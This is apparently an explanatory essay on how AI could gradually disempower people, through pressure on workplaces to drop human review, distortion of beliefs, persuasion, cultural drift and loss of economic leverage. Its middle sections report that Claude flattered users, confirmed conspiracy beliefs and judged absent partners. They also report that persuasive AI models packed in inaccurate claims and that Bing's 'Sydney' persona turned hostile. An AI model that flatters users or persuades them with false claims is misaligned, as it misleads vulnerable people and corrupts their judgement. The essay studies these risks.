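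AI companies are unusual workplaces because their staff understand the systems well and have strong reasons to try them. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance, insurance and property, and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, at firms whose use of AI ranged from first experiments to large-scale use. EconoTimes reports that workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent pattern in how the skills the jobs required changed.

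That result fits the early stages of delegation but can't show what happens later. An employee who becomes a supervisor may gain influence, because she now directs work that used to take five people. Or she may end up approving 600 decisions a day, with little time to consider each one. Interviews can establish that her duties changed, but finding out whether she gained influence would require a record of how often she changes an outcome. The companies in the study also wanted to experiment with AI and talk about it, so they don't represent employers in general.

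### Can AI decide what to try next?

People at AI companies still make most of the high-level choices, perhaps because AI is worse at them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this explanation in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every case. This let the researchers measure judgement apart from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The comparison used the best human attempt on each problem.

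Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that human standard, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost about one thirtieth as much as the experts'. Results like these give an employer a strong reason to let AI choose the experiments and less reason to pay an expert to approve each one.

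People still made the decisions that framed the test. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that gave quick, easily checked feedback, and they defined what counted as a good score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave AI agents the more open task of discovering a new training technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The two results are consistent if AI is already better than experts at searching for ways to reach a known goal but still much worse at finding useful new ideas.

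Choices of goal are also harder to score. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which models have to predict which proposal experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. When experts disagree this often, a manager can't easily show that an AI system chose the wrong project. People may keep making these decisions themselves for longer because nobody can prove that AI makes better ones, but if they do hand the decisions over, they will find it harder to notice mistakes.

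### An illustration of competitive pressure

A firm that pays for careful review to avoid empty approval still faces the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. How soon it would fall behind depends on how large its rivals' advantage is, as a simple model shows. The model's numbers are invented and are not a forecast.

Suppose that firms which skip human review grow faster than other firms in their industry by c a year. Their odds against the other firms, meaning their market share divided by everyone else's, multiply by e^(ct) after t years, where e is about 2.718. With 10% of the market they start at odds of 1 to 9, and they reach half the market when the odds are even:

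(1/9) × e^(ct) = 1, so t = ln 9 / c ≈ 2.2 / c

This takes about 44 years if c is 0.05 and about 7 if c is 0.30. Going from half the market to 90% takes equally long. An advantage of 5% a year would give courts, unions and legislators decades to respond. At 30%, most of an industry could change hands before a new trainee became a senior reviewer.

The size of c depends on how much a firm saves by skipping review and how much the extra mistakes cost. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect savings. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing and run it day and night, while a company that employs people must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards. If skipping review also exposes a firm to a 2% chance each year of an error that destroys it, c falls from 0.05 to about 0.03, and firms that skip review take 73 years to reach half the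 market. If the extra mistakes cost more than the review, c is negative and the firms that skip review shrink.

Some companies seem to have found that c was negative for them. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) describes firms that automated jobs and later brought human roles back or redesigned them to work alongside the AI. It attributes these reversals to early adopters overestimating how far they could safely automate entire jobs, as opposed to individual tasks. It also finds that AI continues to reduce workforces in many industries, so the reversals are corrections within a wider trend. Whether these firms keep their human reviewers depends on whether the reviewers continue to catch expensive mistakes as the systems improve.

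The model leaves out imitation. If careful firms copied their faster rivals as soon as they saw them winning, the change would come sooner than the formula predicts. It would come later if customers paid extra for a human decision, as some patients might. None of the workplace figures above measures c, so the model can show how much the timing depends on c but not how fast any real industry will change.

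Public offices fit the model poorly, because a slow planning department doesn't lose its market to a fast one. Their pressure to automate comes from budgets, backlogs and comparisons with other offices. A minister who sees one region clear its benefit claims in two days will ask why another takes two months. Officials can resist this pressure more easily than a firm facing bankruptcy can, and people affected by a decision may be able to appeal to a human judge outside the office. But if the appeal body uses the same summary and score, it may repeat the original decision. Police forces and armies face stronger pressure, since their opponents may automate too.

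### Rules that bind everyone, and where they leak

A rule that binds every firm can remove the pressure, which a single firm can't do by reviewing its own decisions. If all firms must carry out the same review, none can grow faster by skipping it. Then c is zero, e^(ct) stays at 1, and the careful firms that began with 10% of the market keep that share. Customers may pay more or wait longer because of the reviews.

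This works only if the rule requires actual review. If the law requires only a human signature, the advantage returns to whichever firm signs fastest, and competition will reward firms for approving decisions without reviewing them.

Foreign competition can also weaken a review rule. Suppose firms in countries with the rule hold 90% of a world market, and firms elsewhere hold 10% and skip review. The same arithmetic applies between countries, and at a c of 0.30 the firms that skip review would have half the market in about 7 years. The danger is greatest for things that trade easily, such as software, insurance and engineering design. Hospitals and local planning offices face little foreign competition. A country can protect its home market by applying the rule to foreign sellers too, but its exporters will still compete abroad against firms that skip review.

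Work can move around a restriction even within one company. In August, OpenAI imposed extra security rules on research with its Astra model. The following week, the computing it devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. This shift was consistent with the rules, which OpenAI intended to restrict only Astra, but it shows how quickly an organisation can redirect its resources when one use becomes harder.

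Firms can redirect decisions in the same way. A bank's officers might carefully review each loan, as national law requires, but rely on credit scores that the bank buys from a country with no such law. They would then be reviewing the last step of a decision that an AI system abroad had largely made.

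## How reliance on AI affects beliefs, values and culture

Reliance on AI can affect what people want as well as what they get to decide. Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass through a wood. A resident asks an AI system how the road would affect traffic and wildlife, whether it would be selfish to oppose it, and how to word her letter to the council. She then votes and sends the letter. But the system may have misinformed her about the wood, talked her out of something she cares about, or written a letter that doesn't express her view. If so, the council still doesn't know what she wants, even though she has exercised her rights to vote and to write to it.

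Parents, priests and newspapers have long shaped what people believe, so influence alone can't count as a loss of agency. It is hard to say which kinds of influence do.

### When people hand over a judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. They use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. Each of the resident's three questions could lead to one of these failures.

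On this definition, losing a skill or deferring to an adviser isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation, for example, isn't harmed in this sense. The definition also leaves out part of human agency, since a citizen may see her situation accurately and act on her values yet have no influence over her government.

Chat records show what people typed but rarely what they truly value. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of the three failures. They draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

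### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. To protect privacy, AI also grouped the conversations and summarised each group.

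| What may become distorted | Rated moderate | Rated severe | What Claude most often did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | Agreed with what the user already believed |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude systematically | Passed judgement on someone's character |
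| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Wrote complete messages for the user to send |

Severe cases were rare. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. All three distortions were more likely when users were vulnerable, though vulnerability isn't itself a form of disempowerment.

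The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that technical glitches and chance meetings proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of a quarrel. Some users asked for romantic messages dozens of times in a conversation, and Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

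Claude distorted users' beliefs mainly by agreeing too readily or by sounding certain about things nobody could know, such as what an absent person was thinking. It seldom made up facts outright. Users usually invited this by asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and they rarely pushed back. The typical danger in these records is therefore an assistant that flatters people rather than one that steers them towards a goal of its own.

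Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message that Claude drafted and then regretting it. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message may never return to say so, and most of those who adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

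These rates don't measure how many people are affected. Severe cases of distorted belief probably cluster among a small number of users, many of them in distress. If they instead occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one. The study examined each conversation separately, so its results are consistent with either a slight risk to nearly everyone or a serious risk to a few.

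### Did the problem grow, and did users mind?

To look for a trend, the team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise has several possible explanations. People brought more personal topics to Claude, but this can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. As the models improved, fewer users would have had basic errors to complain about, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time of the sharpest increase, but the rise took several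 months, so the releases alone are unlikely to have caused it.

Users gave flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, probably because the signs of these harms often included regret. People seem to dislike some forms of disempowerment once they notice them, but it's hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false.

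Training an assistant only to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people prefer. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't greatly change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that ordinary training neither pushed Claude strongly towards such answers nor reliably discouraged them.

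The study covers only Claude, and other companies' assistants may attract different users and behave differently. The ratings are also rough. Over 95% were within one step of a human rater's, but on a four-step scale, a moderate case could still be rated severe. Friends also take sides in quarrels after hearing one account, and the study doesn't show whether people who ask Claude end up with worse judgements than if they had asked a friend.

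### How far AI can move opinions

In most of these conversations the user chose the direction and Claude went along with it, but a political campaign or government would want to choose the direction itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models can move people towards a chosen position. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side they argued for, and the researchers estimate that combining the most effective methods would raise this to 15.9 points.

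Tailoring AI's arguments to each person, which many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with claims that sounded factual, but this made them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one by having it write several replies each time and send the one that another model predicted would persuade best. Restrictions at the largest companies therefore wouldn't stop others from building persuasive AI.

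AI now also outperforms skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win cash prizes. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage came from speed. AI replied with about 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong.

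Changing someone's opinion doesn't always change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Much of AI's effect on political action may therefore come from mobilising people who already agree, which can change whose views are heard even when opinions stay the same.

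### How long the effects last

Most of these effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. In the study that tested debaters and canvassers, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In a separate test, AI raised much more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that five-minute chats made American partisans feel warmer towards the other side, but most of this effect faded within a week.

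*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a more durable effect. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a study that pushed some people towards the extremes would be more convincing.

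An effect that fades can still matter if people talk to AI often. Suppose someone discusses an issue with the same assistant once a month, each conversation moves her opinion 9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next one. The shift just after each conversation would level off at 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points. If she stopped, it would fall below one point within three months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave testing whether repeated conversations add up this way to future research. If they do, an assistant could sustain a shift in someone's opinion, but only while she kept using it.

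The researchers also paid people to take part in the experiments. Outside them, few people spend fifteen minutes letting an AI try to change their mind about a policy. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' messages in conversations about politics were for seeking information, writing or working on documents. An assistant can influence people through such requests, for example by leaving one side of a dispute out of a summary. But the experiments tested open argument, so they can't show how large this less obvious influence is.

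### How a culture could drift away from people

Even if each conversation with an AI has a small effect, AI might change a society by changing the ideas in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. So far every variant has needed people to carry it, which has protected people in two ways. Useful practices, such as recipes and methods for settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful practices could do only limited damage before they ran out of followers. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy and so depended on converts, and only a handful of members remain.

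AI could weaken these protections because it can produce ideas, choose which ones people see and respond to them. Suppose one AI system writes articles about an extreme fasting diet because they hold readers' attention. Another puts them at the top of people's feeds, and a third summarises them for anyone who asks about losing weight. The articles then enter the training data of later models, which become more likely to recommend the diet. The diet could keep spreading after its first followers had fallen ill and given it up. But it would still need human readers, and those who fell ill could warn them. The protections would fail completely only if AI systems also became a large part of the audience, so that ideas could spread among them whatever happened to people.

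Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster. Societies took decades to learn to recognise spam and addictive feeds. AI systems could invent and test new ways of holding attention much faster than people could learn to resist them. Avoiding AI would be difficult, because it offers patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and because anyone who avoided it might lose touch with friends who socialised through it.

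An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Later models from other companies could slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, although *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes it as a cultural pattern that AI training spread without people. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public text, but people also noticed this pattern, and companies adjusted their models to suppress it.

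People could lose influence over the wider culture even as their own culture flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists now use modern tools to reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. People might similarly enjoy more and better stories than ever while AI systems determined which ideas shaped schools and politics. In the worst case, culture would serve AI systems, and people would be a resource to win over in disputes they couldn't follow.

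Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment is especially dangerous because it is hard to detect. People notice when they lose a job, and they may notice when their votes stop mattering. But if AI changes what they want, they may be satisfied with the result and see nothing to resist. Sharma and colleagues' data fit this argument, since users gave thumbs-up ratings to conversations that may have misled them.

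The argument also risks becoming impossible to test, because if contentment counts as a sign that AI has captured people's values, both complaint and contentment confirm the theory. Values also change for good reasons. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, and few people today would call its spread a loss of agency. A better test is whether people still hold their new values after they learn how they acquired them, hear the opposing case and spend time away from the AI system. Researchers could run this test on volunteers, though it would be harder in a society where everyone used the same few systems.

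### From individual users to a civilisation

The findings about individuals show that some people willingly hand over personal judgements to AI, that AI can change opinions, and that people often fail to notice when it is wrong. These findings support part of the cultural argument. To show that a whole society was losing control of its culture, researchers would also need evidence that the effects last, reach most people and push in a consistent direction.

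Errors in what AI assistants tell people can cancel out across a society if they push people in different directions. For example, an assistant that agrees with everybody strengthens one user's belief in a conspiracy theory and another user's contempt for people who believe it. This could make it harder for a society to agree on facts and act together, but it wouldn't move everyone towards the same values. Assistants are more likely to push people steadily in one direction if most people use a few assistants that share the same bias, or if one company deliberately adjusts what its assistant tells users.

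Even a consistent bias might change few votes. About 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election, according to a survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). If 2% of them had switched from one party to its rival as a result, that would be 0.26% of the electorate, which would change the gap between the parties by about half a percentage point. That could decide a very close election, but it is far from a loss of control over politics. The 13% and the 2% could both grow as more people use AI, but opponents could also use AI to push back.

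Sharma and colleagues suggest that individuals' use of AI could also affect society through their work. People who use AI may outcompete those who don't. If their reports, lessons and films express values that nobody involved really holds, they could displace work that reflects what people care about. This could happen without a lasting change in anyone's opinions. A teacher might use an AI system's reading list every year because it saves her a weekend, even though she still believes she would have chosen better books herself. The mechanism is plausible, but the study contains no evidence about the values in finished work. The team also notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without distorted judgement in individuals.

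### How AI can help people judge for themselves

AI can also strengthen people's agency by helping them understand their choices. In experiments by Luettgau and colleagues, 2,858 people in Britain researched subjects such as immigration and climate change. Those who used a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. Those who used a search engine improved just as much, but the chatbot users finished 6–10% faster. The result was the same when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report a similar result from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without online help, and about as much as those who used Google.

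These findings are compatible with the persuasion experiments. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people who were looking for facts had learned them, whereas the AI system in the persuasion experiments was arguing for a policy. A chatbot could teach someone only true facts about immigration and still influence her views by choosing which facts to include.

AI may also improve how people reason. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large two weeks later. An assistant could apply this to the bypass vote by asking the resident what she values about the wood before giving her arguments for either side. Much of the political help people already ask AI for is practical, such as dealing with forms and public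 offices. Helping someone understand a benefits decision and appeal against it gives her more influence over her life.

Citizens could also use AI to hold politicians to account. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that they could quickly compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements. He points to a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expense claims for suspicious payments and publishes the results. Most citizens don't have time to check thousands of receipts by hand.

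Page thinks this hopeful outcome depends on AI systems serving each user's interests, and on competition and transparency limiting how far companies can shape what their systems tell people. Equal access wouldn't be enough. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best AI, the company that supplies it can decide which positions it will argue for. A resident who asks such an assistant about the bypass might learn a lot about traffic but never hear the best argument for keeping the wood.

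## How people lose economic leverage

Even if AI left people's judgement intact, they could lose influence if nobody needed to pay for their work. Workers can withhold their labour and choose how to spend their wages, and governments depend partly on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these forms of leverage at once, because they depend on people being able to earn money through useful work.

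An accountancy firm might spend £60 of every £100 it earns on salaries. If it brings in AI systems and keeps only a few senior staff, that might fall to £20. Its labour share, meaning the part of its income that goes to people for their work, would then have fallen from 60% to 20%. The £40 saved would go to the firm's owners and the company that supplies the AI. If this happened across a whole economy, most of what employees used to earn would go to the owners of capital, which includes data centres, machines and land as well as money.

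If AI systems did most accounting work, the remaining accountants would gain little by going on strike. Workers would also find it harder to hold back an industry by refusing to work in it. A company that sells something harmful may now have to pay extra to attract good staff, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such companies to have no trouble getting capable AI workers.

Lower wages also leave people with less to spend. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, so many companies could lose sales. But no company can prevent this by keeping staff it doesn't need, since its employees spend most of their wages elsewhere. Businesses can also sell to customers other than ordinary households. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people, expect AI companies, landlords, energy suppliers and wealthy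 owners to trade with one another. For example, a builder that loses its orders for family houses can build data centres instead.

### When the labour share would fall to zero

Economists disagree about how far the labour share would fall, largely because they differ in whether they assume AI can do everything that growth depends on. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that it can. In his model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and the world's supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and "supplementary" if growth can continue without it, as may be true of crafts and hospitality.

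The supply of human work is limited, so the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. Computing and human work then simply add together. In the simplest version of the model,

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human work, and A is what one unit of computing produces. Total wages come to A × H, because employers won't pay people more than it would cost to replace them. The labour share is therefore H / (Q + H). When Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. When Q has grown to 99 times H, they receive 1%, although their wages are the same as before.

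Restrepo's figures give a very rough idea of how long this might take. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains' capacity in 13 to 23 years. But a machine may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

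Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Some of them could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much. The argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that people who also needed land or energy would have to compete with the AI economy for them, though he expects AI to help expand the supply.

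In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure than he is that workers would gain. Restrepo compares a world without automation to one with full automation, but today's workers already live with partial automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Restrepo expects sudden pay cuts if the main obstacle to automation is a lack of suitable algorithms, because each breakthrough could remove the scarcity that made a skill valuable. If the main obstacle is a lack of computing power, he expects wages to adjust more smoothly.

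### When people would keep a share

The labour share stays above zero if growth still depends on something that only people can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which AI does all the mental work but at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. If the economy always spends 30% of its income on physical work, the labour share settles at 30% no matter how much computing power there is.

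People might also keep a share because customers want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which spectators pay to watch because they want to see people struggle and win. Restrepo doubts that this applies to most services, and asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman medical AI for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". Even where people keep the work, in his model their pay can't exceed the cost of automating that work. A preference for people also can't protect jobs unless someone can pay for them. Drago and Laine point out that most parents may want a human teacher, but this doesn't give a government a reason to fund the school.

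Scarce materials offer workers less protection. If a shortage of minerals or energy slowed the growth of computing, the labour share might fall more slowly, but the owners of mines and power stations would collect much of the income. High costs could also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

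Short of full automation, workers' economic leverage depends heavily on how readily employers switch between people and AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that when AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to people, employers increase their use of AI relative to people by more than 10%. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share of income falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, but wages still rise as long as it stays below about 3. In the paper's main case, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so labour's share falls from 53% to about 52.5%.

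Other models also distinguish labour's share of income from the amount people earn. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that automation can raise average wages while reducing the labour share, if the share starts above the level at which wages are highest. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income can persist even as the last tasks that require people disappear, provided that AI makes workers productive enough or they have enough capital to work with. A fall in the labour share is therefore poor evidence that people are getting poorer, but better evidence that the economy depends less on them.

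### What the figures show so far

The American labour share had already fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% from the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). It fell further in the third quarter, when it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

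These figures cover businesses outside farming. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) puts the share at 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. The share therefore fell 1.8 percentage points in a year, after falling an average of about 0.15 points a year between 1980 and 2025. But one year is a short period, and statisticians often revise these figures.

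Much of the fall in labor's share of income has causes other than AI. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the fall to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall after the COVID-19 pandemic resembled those after earlier recessions. Some of the decline may also reflect how business owners report their income. The newsletter econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites research that attributes about a third of it to owners who report pay for their own work as profit, which lowers their taxes.

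Even the timing of the fall in the labour share depends on the measure. Haver Analytics, which adjusts the share to leave out certain taxes, found that it fell by about eight points between 2000 and 2022. Its series runs to early 2026, and the firm says the further fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

Figures on jobs don't show that AI has made workers unnecessary either. Hiring was weak in the second quarter, but Roytburg reports that hours worked across the economy still rose by 0.3%, while output rose by 1.7%. The losses so far may fall on people starting their careers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites 2025 research in which prospects worsened for young workers in jobs exposed to AI but not for experienced ones.

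A long period of stagnant pay would harm people even if new jobs eventually appeared. Irwin and colleagues compare this danger to Engels' Pause, from about 1790 to 1830, when British output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Handloom weavers displaced by machines had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

### How a government could come to need workers less

Workers can lose leverage over a government even if their pay and taxes stay the same. The invented figures below illustrate this. Both columns tax pay at 25% and income from capital at 20%.

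| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Income from work | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 240 |
| Tax on work | 15 | 15 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 48 |
| Total revenue | 23 | 63 |
| Workers' part of revenue | 65% | 24% |

If a general strike cut off all tax on work before automation, the government would lose nearly two thirds of its revenue. After automation, it would still collect 48 if the machines kept running, which is more than twice its entire earlier budget. Taxing wages more heavily couldn't restore the old balance, because workers would have to pay 90 to supply 65% of revenue again, and they earn only 60.

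The example leaves out sales taxes and the savings that many workers hold in shares, so it understates how much ordinary people would contribute. It also doesn't show that the government would treat them badly. With almost three times the revenue, the government could afford better schools and hospitals than before, but it would lose a financial reason to provide them.

Drago and Laine suggest that changes in government revenue could be a warning sign. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the example, capital's share of revenue rises from 35% to 76%, which would make the government about as dependent on taxing capital as Saudi Arabia's is on oil.

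### The comparison with rentier states

Drago and Laine think rentier states show how a government may behave when it doesn't need its people to be productive. A government that taxes wages and ordinary businesses collects more revenue when it provides schools, roads and reliable courts. One funded by oil needs only enough workers and roads to extract the oil and get it to a port.

They call the AI version the "intelligence curse", in which companies and governments that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. Laine had argued earlier in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI that replaces labour makes people less important and things such as factories and data centres more important. He worried about humanity's collective position as well as inequality between rich and poor.

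Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, whereas AI and robots might eventually do that work too. A government that expects its oil to run out also has a reason to develop other industries, but AI doesn't run out.

But oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle controlled the wealth. Irwin and colleagues describe most Omanis as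 living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt. That supports part of Drago and Laine's case, because these rulers were generous out of a need to keep the public quiet. But it also shows that people can have leverage over a government that doesn't depend on their taxes.

### What oil does to democracy

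The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that in a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait, oil lowered the democracy score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. In a 2012 book, he reported that oil states were about 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers. These differences are substantial, but oil producers can still be democracies.

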